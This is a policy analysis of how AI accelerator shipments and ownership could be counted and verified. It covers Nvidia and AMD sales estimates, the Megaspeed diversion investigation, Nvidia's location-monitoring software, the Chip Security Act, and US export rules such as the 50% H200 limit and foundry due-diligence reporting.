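For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's quarterly table puts Instinct revenue at $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion, out of a segment total of $4.34 billion. The accompanying text gives $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion. Using the table's range, AMD could have shipped anywhere from 57,000 to 109,000 Instinct chips, even if all of them were from the MI350 series at $22,000 to $30,000 each. The highest figure is almost twice the lowest, while the price ranges for Nvidia's Blackwells in nearly the same quarter produced a spread of less than 30%.

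Prices for AMD's chips are uncertain partly because large customers negotiate their own. Epoch AI estimates that an MI325X costs $10,000 to $20,000, with the low end allowing for discounts to large cloud companies while demand was weak. The best-documented case is the U.S. government's purchase of the El Capitan supercomputer, which contains about 44,500 of AMD's MI300A chips. Most AMD sales leave no comparable public record, but for El Capitan both the number of chips and the system's cost are public, so Epoch AI could derive a price of $6,000 to $7,500 per chip.

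AMD's data-centre revenue rose 97% from a year earlier to $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, says both Instinct and EPYC had record sales but gives no separate figure for either.

A statement by AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, allows a rough upper limit on Instinct revenue. She said that server sales to cloud and enterprise customers had both more than doubled, apparently referring to CPUs. Epoch AI's estimates imply that CPUs and other products brought in $1.9 billion to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If that revenue at least doubled, it reached $3.9 billion to $5.3 billion or more a year later, and Instinct brought in at most $3.3 billion to $4.7 billion. This range is still wide, and converting it to a number of chips would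 require prices for AMD's newest accelerator, the MI455X, and the share of sales that came from older models.

### Contracts measured in gigawatts

AMD's supply contracts with OpenAI and Meta tie some terms to how much capacity AMD delivers, measured in gigawatts of electrical power rather than in chips. As deliveries reach agreed amounts, and if other conditions are met, the customers earn warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares. Someone therefore has to establish that each amount has been delivered. The two sides have some reason to check each other's numbers, because the customer gains from a high delivery figure, while every new share dilutes the holdings of AMD's existing shareholders.

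Before inspectors could use a milestone in gigawatts as evidence of the number of chips, they would need to know the chip model and how the contract defines capacity. Epoch AI puts a data centre's total power draw at roughly twice the combined rated power of its chips. If an accelerator were rated at 2 kilowatts, a gigawatt of chip power would mean 500,000 accelerators, while a gigawatt of data-centre power would mean about 250,000.

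Warrants also complicate estimates from revenue. Under US accounting rules, a company generally treats shares it gives to a customer for buying its products as a discount, so it reports less revenue per chip. Dividing that revenue by the original contract price would undercount the chips. Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) reports that this effect was a main topic of AMD's November 2026 results call.

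Most of the deliveries under these contracts are probably still to come. AMD planned to increase production of Helios, its new rack, in the fourth quarter of 2026, and Meta was still testing early systems in November. Each Helios rack holds 72 MI455X GPUs (Martin, 2026, *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026*). If AMD published the number of racks it delivered, outsiders could count most of these chips without knowing prices.

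### What a mandatory report would add

Requiring Nvidia and AMD to report units shipped by model would remove the two largest sources of error in the public estimates, which are prices and the split of revenue between models. For AMD, it would also remove the need to guess how much revenue comes from accelerators. Neither company would have to reveal what any customer paid.

The report would also count chips that are hard to identify from revenue categories. It could list the H200 separately from the H100 and include the L40s that Epoch AI leaves out. It would cover Nvidia's "Edge Computing" segment, which had $8.2 billion of revenue in the latest quarter. That segment is mostly for products used outside data centres, including the DGX Station, which Nvidia markets as a desktop supercomputer. A rule based on data-centre revenue would miss any powerful accelerators sold in that segment.

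To be useful, the rule would have to settle some definitions in advance:

- **The unit.** The rule should specify packages, to prevent another mix-up like the one over Blackwell.
- **The date.** Nvidia sold about a million GPUs in the worked quarter, or 80,000 a week. If Nvidia counted chips when they left the warehouse and an inspector counted them on arrival a week later, their totals could differ by that much with no error on either side.
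- **Chips without a sale.** Nvidia and AMD may keep some accelerators for testing or research, lend samples to customers, and replace faulty chips under warranty. These chips exist, but a sales ledger may not show them. If a company counts a replacement without subtracting the chip it replaced, its total will be too high.

Inspectors would still have to check the numbers, and they could use revenue to do so. Multiplying the number of chips of each model by its average price and adding up the results should give roughly the revenue in the company's audited accounts. This could expose some false descriptions. For instance, if Nvidia reported GB300s as H20s, the revenue per chip would be nearly four times the price of an H20.

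With only public information, though, this check can miss large omissions. The Blackwell test was off by 15% even though, as far as anyone knows, nobody was hiding anything. If Nvidia left 15% of its Blackwells out of a report for the quarter in the worked example, about 145,000 packages, or some 370,000 H100-equivalents, would be missing, and an outsider might attribute the discrepancy to a wrong price assumption. Inspectors with access to the invoices would know the actual prices and could detect much smaller omissions.

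Inspectors can't use invoices to find a chip that was sold off the books, because both the chip and the payment would be missing from the accounts. They would again need the packaging plant's count, and they would also need to follow individual serial numbers, because two totals can match by chance or when an omission in one place offsets a double count in another.

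## Nvidia's customer records and the Megaspeed case

Even with an accurate count of Nvidia's shipments, an inspector would not know who has the chips, because many of Nvidia's customers pass them on. The US government is investigating a possible diversion of chips involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

### Direct and indirect customers

Nvidia's annual report divides buyers into direct customers, which buy from Nvidia itself, and indirect customers, which buy through a direct customer. Direct customers include server makers, distributors, system integrators (firms that assemble a working installation from parts), cloud companies and AI developers. Indirect customers include other businesses, public bodies and "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

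Cloud companies and AI developers are on both lists, so the same company could buy some chips directly from Nvidia and others inside a server maker's machines. Even chips bought directly may not go straight to a data centre, because some direct customers hire an outside integrator to finish the build. In that case, the first delivery address may well be the integrator's factory.

Nvidia's filings give the revenue shares of its largest direct customers but not their names. In the fiscal year to January 2026, one accounted for 22% of revenue (about $47.5 billion) and another for 14% (about $30.2 billion). According to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026), which draws on the filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the first half of the current fiscal year, about $78 billion in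 all.

Nvidia could therefore identify the first recipients of almost half its sales by naming three companies. Any large cloud company among them probably holds the chips it bought, but an inspector would have to question any server makers to learn where their chips went.

Outsiders can narrow down the names a little. Nvidia also reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters:

| Headquarters | Revenue, year to January 2026 |
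|---|---|
| United States | $149.6 billion |
| Taiwan | $42.3 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $19.7 billion |
| Everywhere else | $4.3 billion |

The 22% customer spent more than all Taiwanese customers combined, so it is probably American, unless Nvidia splits one corporate group's spending between several countries.

These figures are a poor guide to where the chips are. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be somewhere else. "Sovereign AI", Nvidia's loose term for projects that build up another country's AI capacity, made up 15% of data-centre revenue in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about $29 billion, and Nvidia says the main customers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. All five countries fall under "everywhere else", which accounts for only $4.3 billion. Most of the sovereign AI revenue must be listed under other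 countries, presumably because a server maker or another company there placed the order.

Nvidia estimates how much its indirect customers buy. According to its annual report, as quoted by Epoch AI, it bases the estimate on customers' purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and "other sources". A server maker's order might name the cloud company that wants the machines, or an unusual configuration might point to one buyer. This probably works well for Microsoft or Meta, which buy enormous quantities, and much less well for a small cloud company that buys a few racks through a reseller.

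Nvidia can also change how it groups its customers after reporting the figures. In one quarterly table, it put hyperscale revenue for the quarter to January 2026 at $33.8 billion, or 54% of data-centre revenue. In the next quarter's table, after a reclassification, it put hyperscale revenue for that same quarter at $42.2 billion, or 68%. Total data-centre revenue for the quarter was the same in both tables, so the $8.4 billion difference came from moving revenue between categories. An agreement should ask for customer names because figures reported only by category could change in the same way.

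### How far public data trace the chips

Epoch AI has made the most thorough public attempt to work out who owns the world's AI chips. Of the 20.2 million chips in its total, it traced 15.7 million (78%) to named companies and assigned another 1.12 million to China, leaving 3.36 million (17%) unassigned. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

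The 78% overstates how easily sales can be traced, because it includes Google's and Amazon's in-house chips, which hardly needed tracing. Epoch AI assigned every TPU through 2025 to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon because it knew of no completed sales to anyone else. Google received roughly 2 million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025.

Nvidia's chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest US cloud companies own around 60% of Nvidia's installed computing power and that xAI, which merged with SpaceX, owns at least 3%. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is probably the next-largest owner. Roughly a quarter belongs to other owners. Dozens of neoclouds may own most of that share, but Epoch AI knows of no comprehensive breakdown.

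Epoch AI estimates even the largest owners' shares by dividing up totals, not by tracking individual chips. It starts from Nvidia's statements that the biggest cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue, then splits that half using financial analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. For 2025, it attributes 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle.

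Large buyers pay less per chip, so their share of revenue understates their share of chips. If large cloud companies account for a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. Epoch AI puts *h* at about 50% and uses a figure of 5–10% for *d* from the research firm SemiAnalysis, so it raises these companies' chip counts by 3–6%.

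That correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the shares. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, but the research firm Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000. Omdia may have counted only part of the year, and Meta never confirmed carrying out its plan, so nobody outside Meta and Nvidia can say which figure is closer. For AMD, Epoch AI relies mainly on one Omdia estimate, and its range for Meta's share of 2025 sales is 30% to 60% for most Instinct models.

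Estimates are much more precise when an owner publishes its own figures. CoreWeave disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024. For 2025 it gave only the electrical capacity of its data centres, from which Epoch AI estimated that it had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of the year, with a 90% range of 507,000 to 534,000. That range depends on some assumptions about which models CoreWeave bought, but an outsider could not make nearly as precise an estimate from Nvidia's revenue.

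The owner isn't always obvious, either. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing hardware, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or part-own the site, and OpenAI is the customer for the computing power. If Oracle bought the servers through a server maker, Nvidia's invoice would be made out to that company instead. The rules for a registry would have to specify whether to record the owner of the chips, the operator of the building or the user.

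For export controls, the gap between buyers and holders matters most in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Epoch AI separately estimated that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its central estimate for all Nvidia computing power China has bought officially since 2022 is 400,000 H100-equivalents, so Chinese customers may have obtained more from smugglers in two years than from official sales in four. Epoch AI assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from sales that Nvidia attributed to CoreWeave, xAI or the largest cloud companies. It thinks most passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud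 companies in Asia. Nvidia would have recorded these chips as ordinary sales to companies outside China.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a smaller cloud company of this kind. Epoch AI describes an allegation that Megaspeed's data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had ordered from Nvidia, and that the missing chips may have gone to China.

The official steps in the case are better documented than the chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports this sequence from the US Justice and Commerce departments:

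- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation after identifying a possible diversion of chips.
- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, agents of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspected a site in Singapore with local law enforcement.
- After the inspection, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

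The EconoTimes account omits how many chips Megaspeed bought, which models they were, and whether a server maker or reseller handled the sale. It also omits what the agents found and what checks Nvidia had made before June 2025. These facts would show whether Nvidia's customer records failed or whether the chips disappeared after the sale was recorded accurately.

Nobody has publicly proved that the missing chips went to China. When the Justice Department described the case publicly, it accused neither Nvidia nor anyone at Commerce of breaking the rules. The senior Democrats on two House committees have asked Commerce whether Nvidia contacted investigators, and whether officials halted the inquiry or transferred it to the Justice Department. They requested documents by 1 December 2026. Their claims about how officials handled the case were still under review in late November.

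A shortfall of this size can also have an innocent cause. Cloud companies often receive chips before they have the power or space to run them. Epoch AI's model of CoreWeave implies that the company owned about 23,000 uninstalled GPUs at the end of 2025. A large buyer could therefore have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than on its invoices without having diverted any. But chips that are waiting for power have to be in a warehouse, and the buyer should be able to produce them with the right serial numbers. The counts may also differ because one side counted dies and the other counted packages.

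The timeline suggests that regular reports from designers would have saved investigators time. Commerce opened its investigation at least four months before it asked for Nvidia's records. If Nvidia had already been reporting its customers' orders, investigators could have had those figures on the first day. They would still have needed to count the chips in Singapore, and to get a server maker's invoices if Megaspeed had bought through one.

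Nvidia's "no sell" list is of limited use after chips have been diverted. It can prevent further direct sales to a company, and further indirect sales if server makers and resellers also refuse to supply that company. It doesn't help locate chips the company already has.

### Nvidia's compliance programme

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make some customers show where their chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* (2026) notes that Congress was due to question the company that week about how its advanced chips had ended up in China.

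The main change is that Nvidia will now require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software it had previously presented as optional. The requirement is meant to let neoclouds verify the identity and location of their products in BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that products remain where they are permitted to be, and would apply the Commerce Department's new rule on remote access to chips worldwide.

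Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement, probably less than 1% of the GPUs Nvidia has sold since 2022. In late 2025, Nvidia was selling 100,000 GPUs in less than nine days.

The new requirement will raise the number, and its target is sensible because many smuggled chips seem to pass through small cloud companies in Asia. But it does not cover American neoclouds or the large American cloud companies, which own most of Nvidia's chips. It also seems to leave out servers that a server maker or reseller diverts before any cloud company receives them. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants shipped at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion.

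The software is most useful when combined with sales records. Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia has bought 20,000 GPUs, and Fleet Intelligence shows 17,000 of them at its registered site. The other 3,000 might be in crates, under repair or in another country, and the software can't tell which. But Nvidia or BIS would know how many chips to ask about, and could demand to see them. If the neocloud had bought its machines from a server maker, Nvidia would need the server maker's invoices to learn that the total was 20,000, because otherwise the 17,000 working GPUs would look like a complete fleet.

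Several details will determine how much the programme adds to the record. When it announced the requirement, Nvidia did not say whether it applies to chips that customers already have, or what happens to a customer that stops reporting. Nvidia will also have to decide which customers count as neoclouds, since a buyer could describe itself as an ordinary business buying chips for its own use. The software's check that a GPU is genuine does not work on the 4 million Hoppers.

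A further problem for an international body is that the programme is designed for audits by a US agency under US export rules. Other governments would have no right to see the data unless an agreement gave them one, and some might not trust location data from an American company's software.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks to prevent the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. By November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting on the bill.

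As drafted, the bill would allow companies to verify a chip's location by inspecting the facility, attesting to the location, or having the chip send a signal. These options would produce very different evidence. An attestation might only repeat what a customer told the company, and so add little to a sales record. An inspection is stronger evidence, but it shows only where the chip was that day.

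The strictest option, the signal or "ping", would require a GPU to report its location when it came online. One way to make this hard to fake is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a message goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. China's southernmost large island, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was not in China, if the chip signed its answer with its own cryptographic key. A slow answer would not by itself show that the chip was far away, because network delays can also slow replies from nearby chips.

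The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia took a different view in private. He says its representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the safeguards, saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's requests to confirm his account.

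This is one participant's memory of private conversations, and Foster has an interest in showing that the bill is practical. Still, Nvidia's later actions make the account more believable. Less than three weeks after the account became public, Nvidia said it would require a group of customers to use location-verification software. Nvidia had also confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip was in, though it would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

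The two positions are also easier to reconcile than they appear. Nvidia may well be able to make a chip report its location when the owner cooperates. Making the report reliable when a smuggler controls the machine is harder, and "untested" could fairly describe any solution to that problem. A smuggler could also keep a chip offline so that it sends no signal. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect.

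### What Nvidia can attest to at the time of sale

Nvidia can vouch for its own part in a sale. For the rest, it can pass on what a buyer says or wait for a later check. A report to an international registry would need to separate these, roughly as follows:

| Field | What Nvidia can attest to at sale | What later checks must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Model, quantity and serial numbers | Proof that the chips are present and genuine |
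| Direct customer | Legal name and headquarters | Later changes in who owns or controls it |
| Delivery | Date and first address | Arrival at a data centre |
| Final customer | The name that the direct customer gave, if any | Invoices from server makers and resellers |
| Installation site | The site that the buyer declared | Inspections, Fleet Intelligence or a location signal |
| Current owner | Only the first buyer | Owners' reports of each resale |
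| User of rented chips | Usually nothing | The cloud company's customer records |

A single "customer" field would mix up several of these rows. For a sale to a server maker, Nvidia could truthfully enter the server maker, the cloud company it believed was behind the order, or that cloud company's parent. The parent matters because the location of a company's headquarters doesn't always show who owns it. In November 2026 a group of US senators urged Commerce to address gaps in its rules involving American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

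The easiest improvement would be for Nvidia to require direct customers to name the final customer as a condition of sale. Some presumably do so already, since Nvidia uses purchase orders to estimate its indirect sales. A server maker that builds machines for stock may not yet have a buyer, so it could report the name and the serial numbers when it sold the machines. If the chips later turned up somewhere else, there would be a record of which company had supplied the false name.

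Some chips have no customer. Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventory on 26 July 2026, up from $21.4 billion six months earlier. Part of this is components and unfinished products, but a registry should include the finished accelerators and list Nvidia as their holder.

Rented chips would be the hardest to track using a chip designer's records. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in a Malaysian data centre without any chip crossing a border or changing owner, so even a correct list of owners and locations would not reveal the rental. The cloud company holds the rental contract, and may sign it long after Nvidia has completed the sale.

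## US export rules that already use designers' figures

US law already requires part of this information for some sales. Three BIS export rules require companies to report chip shipments or check who designed a chip. BIS issued them between January 2025 and November 2026 to keep advanced chips from China, so none produces a count of the world's supply. They are still the closest rules in force to the reporting duty a compute agreement would need.

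### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse a licence for such a chip, but it now decides case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and was already on sale in the United States. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but a Blackwell, with a TPP of 40,000, is over the TPP limit.

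To get this treatment, an applicant has to provide:

- the number of units of the product shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there, along with the chip's specifications
- evidence that the total TPP exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped for US use, counted from the first American shipment to the date of the application
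- evidence that the exports won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips for American users
- a list of the intended remote users who are in, or whose parent company is based in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela
- a description of the recipient's physical security and of how it screens its own customers
- the name of an independent American laboratory that will test every shipment before it leaves.

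A merchant designer normally doesn't know who will rent its chips, so it has to get the names of remote users from the buyer. A Chinese cloud company would presumably have to name most of its customers, and the list would go out of date as customers came and went.

The laboratory can't have a financial stake in the deal. It confirms that the chips are no faster than the application states, and it may do this by testing a sample that it chooses from each shipment. It doesn't have to count the chips. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse exports to China from anywhere else, so chips packaged in Taiwan apparently have to pass through the United States on their way to China. That would give officials a chance to count them. There is no similar checkpoint for chips that stay in the United States.

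### Calculating the 50% limit

Suppose a designer sells a chip called the X1, which has a TPP of 16,000, and has shipped 600,000 of them for use in the United States by the date of its application.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TPP shipped for US use | 600,000 × 16,000 | 9.6 billion |
| Limit for China and Macau | 50% of 9.6 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Limit in chips | 4.8 billion ÷ 16,000 | 300,000 |

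A chip's TPP does not affect how many can be exported. If *U* is the number of chips shipped for US use, *C* the number exported and *t* the TPP of each chip, the rule requires *C* × *t* ≤ 0.5 × *U* × *t*, which simplifies to *C* ≤ 0.5 × *U*. An X1 with half the TPP would have the same limit of 300,000 chips.

TPP would matter if two versions of a chip counted as the same product. If the designer could count American sales of the full-speed X1 toward exports of a slower version with a TPP of 8,000, then 4.8 billion TPP would allow 600,000 of the slower chips. BIS seems to have anticipated this. It identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, so the slower X1 would probably need American sales of its own. Applicants must also explain any change in a model's specifications since launch.

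A chip made only for China would have a limit of zero. The limit for a chip still selling in America rises with its sales there. If another 100,000 X1s were sold in America, a later application could cover 50,000 more exports.

The H200's limit has nearly stopped growing. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, puts combined sales of the H100 and H200 outside China at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. From past sales, IFP estimates that the rule could permit exports of 787,000 to 1 million H200s, which implies that Nvidia had shipped about 1.6 million to 2 million for US use. One million H200s would give Chinese AI companies roughly four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself in 2026.

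IFP gives a range because Nvidia doesn't publish H200 sales separately, but Nvidia's licence application would have to state the exact number. The rule doesn't require BIS to publish that number, so the American government could have an exact figure while every other party to a compute agreement had only estimates.

### How the US figure could be wrong

An applicant benefits from a high US figure, because every two chips added to the US total allow one more export. If the X1's designer overstated its US shipments by 10%, it could export 330,000 chips instead of 300,000.

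Honest errors are also likely, because the rule counts chips by where customers use them, and American cloud companies install many of their chips abroad. Suppose American companies bought all 600,000 X1s in the designer's total but installed 90,000 of them in Europe and Asia, while Taiwanese server makers delivered another 40,000 to American data centres. The correct total is 550,000, and the limit falls to 275,000. The designer would need the server makers' and cloud companies' records to work this out.

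Smuggling also raises the limit. A chip bought for an American data centre and then smuggled to China stays in the American total unless the designer learns of the smuggling and subtracts the chip. For every two chips smuggled this way, the designer could legally export one more.

The rule is also unclear about government purchases. The unit count covers shipments to "commercial customers", while the 50% test refers simply to customers in the United States. Leaving out a single order the size of El Capitan's 44,500 AMD chips would lower a product's limit by about 22,000 chips.

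Whoever applies for the licence must provide these numbers. That could be a server maker or distributor, which would have to get the American total from the designer. Two applicants could also each rely on the same 50%, so BIS would need to add up exports across all licences for a product.

BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of applicants' certifications, by any method it considers appropriate. The best way to check the American total would probably be to compare the designer's invoices, by delivery site, with inventories from the largest chip owners.

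### H200 orders and stock in early 2026

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026, at around $27,000 each. That was at least twice as many chips as the 50% limit was likely to allow. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock and made roughly 250,000 more by early March, when it reportedly stopped production while waiting for Beijing to approve the imports. In mid-March Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had secured the Chinese approvals and would restart production.

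IFP estimates that Nvidia's stock had reached about 950,000 H200s by late March, assuming that it had sold none. These figures cover only the first months of the rule. Orders exceeded 2 million chips, the legal maximum was probably no more than 1 million, and deliveries may still have been close to zero. An inspector who treated orders or licences as deliveries would have overcounted deliveries by hundreds of thousands of chips.

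### Why a limit on sales does not limit production

Even with perfect figures, the 50% rule would limit only where H200s go. A designer can refuse a buyer or order fewer chips, but the foundry decides how to use the capacity the designer gives up.

Suppose a plant can finish 1 million accelerators a year. Designer A orders 600,000 and designer B orders the other 400,000. An agreement then requires A to halve its orders.

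| | Designer A | Designer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| B takes none of the freed capacity | 300,000 | 400,000 | 700,000 |
| B takes half of it | 300,000 | 550,000 | 850,000 |
| B takes all of it | 300,000 | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |

A complied fully in all three cases. If other designers take up a share *r* of the 300,000 freed places, total output falls by 300,000 × (1 − *r*), and A does not control *r*.

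Total computing power could even rise. If each of A's chips equals one H100 and each of B's equals two, the plant made 1.4 million H100-equivalents before the cap and would make 1.7 million if B took all the freed capacity.

If memory limits production, cancelling orders for Nvidia's H200 frees memory for a smaller number of B200s, a Blackwell chip, with more computing power in total. Both chips use the same type of high-bandwidth memory stack. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s is enough for 75,000 B200s. IFP calculates that those B200s would have about 1.7 times the processing performance of the H200s.

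In March 2026, Nvidia stopped making H200s for China and reportedly moved the production capacity to Vera Rubin. This is only indirect evidence that capacity would move between companies, because Nvidia controlled both products.

IFP explains why it probably would. Nearly all the leading American AI chips, including Google's and Amazon's, use TSMC's CoWoS packaging. TSMC makes the H200 on a 4-nanometre process and many newer chips on a 3-nanometre one. But the two processes share 85–90% of their tools, and TSMC is already converting capacity from the older process to the newer one. Google's seventh-generation TPU also competes directly with the H200 for memory.

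TSMC also had many customers waiting. In November 2025, its chief executive said demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could supply. Some customers have reportedly offered double the usual price. TSMC reportedly couldn't give Google, which orders through Broadcom, all the packaging capacity it requested for its TPUs. In these conditions, *r* is likely to be close to 1, at least after a delay.

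Designers' orders arguably do set output in practice, because foundries such as TSMC make chips to order. Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's projected output. If it cancelled half of them, about a quarter of the world's main supply of advanced packaging would suddenly be free, and other designers would need finished designs, memory and somewhere to put the chips before they could use it. IFP itself expects capacity to move more slowly between companies than within Nvidia, because suppliers plan production well in advance. Large orders also give TSMC a reason to build new plants, so a lasting cut might slow its expansion.

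A cap on AI chip production has to hold when demand is strong, which is when governments would most want one. TSMC can promise to keep to a cap because it can leave capacity unused, but Nvidia can't promise that Google won't buy the capacity Nvidia gives up. A sudden cut by Nvidia would probably still reduce the number of AI chips made for some months, and a longer cut would also reduce output if demand were weak.

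An inspector could use Nvidia's purchase orders to prove that Nvidia had halved its orders, but would need TSMC's production records to prove that no other customer had made up the difference with its own orders.

Capping every designer would work only until a new one appeared, which might not take long. BIS's list of trusted chip designers named 33 companies when it was first published in January 2025. Many of them don't make AI accelerators but already know how to get advanced chips made.

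A sales limit also does nothing about chips that already exist. Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s before it had the approvals to deliver them to China. If Beijing had never approved the imports, Nvidia could have sold those chips elsewhere.

BIS seems to have recognised that capacity can move, because it requires applicants to show that exports to China won't take capacity from American users. But the rule gives no method for judging this. An applicant can describe what it would do with its own bookings, but only the foundry and the memory makers know which customers would get that capacity next. IFP suggests questions that BIS could ask both applicants and suppliers.

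### Foundries' reports on chip designers

BIS already collects some production figures from foundries. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due-diligence rule, requires foundries to check the companies whose chips they manufacture.

BIS was concerned that designers could lie to foundries about a chip's performance. A foundry's contract may forbid it from analysing the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A designer could also order dies that seem too small to fall under the controls and have another company package them into a faster product.

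Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that chips TSMC made for a Chinese company called Sophgo turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators. In an August 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said Huawei had obtained millions of dies. TSMC could have reported the exact number of dies it made and still named the wrong customer.

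Under the rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry or packaging company that can't overcome this presumption has to follow the licensing rules for such chips. There are three ways to overcome it:

- a designer that BIS has classed as "approved" or "authorized" attests that the chip is below the performance thresholds
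- the foundry verifies the chip itself
- an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion.

Approved designers are companies that US agencies have vetted and listed. The first list included Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Broadcom and Marvell. Applicants must describe their ownership, the advanced chips they expect to design and the chips' intended uses, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Authorized designers qualify more easily. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

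The foundry's reports come close to what a compute agreement would need. BIS's *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators”* (2025) requires the foundry to report every quarter, for each authorized designer, the product names, any known model numbers and the quantity of controlled chips sold. The foundry attaches a vetting form with questions such as whether the order is too large for the company's size, whether the customer is overpaying, and whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination. If any answer is an unexplained "yes", the foundry must investigate before it goes ahead.

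BIS gave this duty to foundries because only a few can make such chips, and those few deal with a much larger number of designers and packaging companies.

But the foundries don't have to report sales to approved designers, so the quarterly figures leave out Nvidia, AMD and the four big cloud companies with in-house programs, which together account for most of the world's AI chips. BIS exempted them because it considered them unlikely to divert chips. The exemption makes sense for catching front companies, but an agreement that counts chips would need figures from the most trustworthy companies too.

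An extended version would also have to say whether it means dies or packages, since the current reports give quantities only of "integrated circuits".

It isn't clear how strictly BIS has enforced the rule. Moolenaar's letter asked the government to enforce it. Tom's Hardware reported that the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not, but that announcement seems to have concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate worldwide licensing system issued in the same month as the foundry rule. BIS has continued to treat the foundry rule as in force. In April 2026, its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for authorized designers to apply for approved status from 13 April to 31 December 2026.

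### The November 2026 rule

The third rule tightens checks on designers and extends export controls to rented computing power. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50), meaning BIS put it into force before taking public comments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia, reportedly worth $12 billion, were then under scrutiny in Washington.

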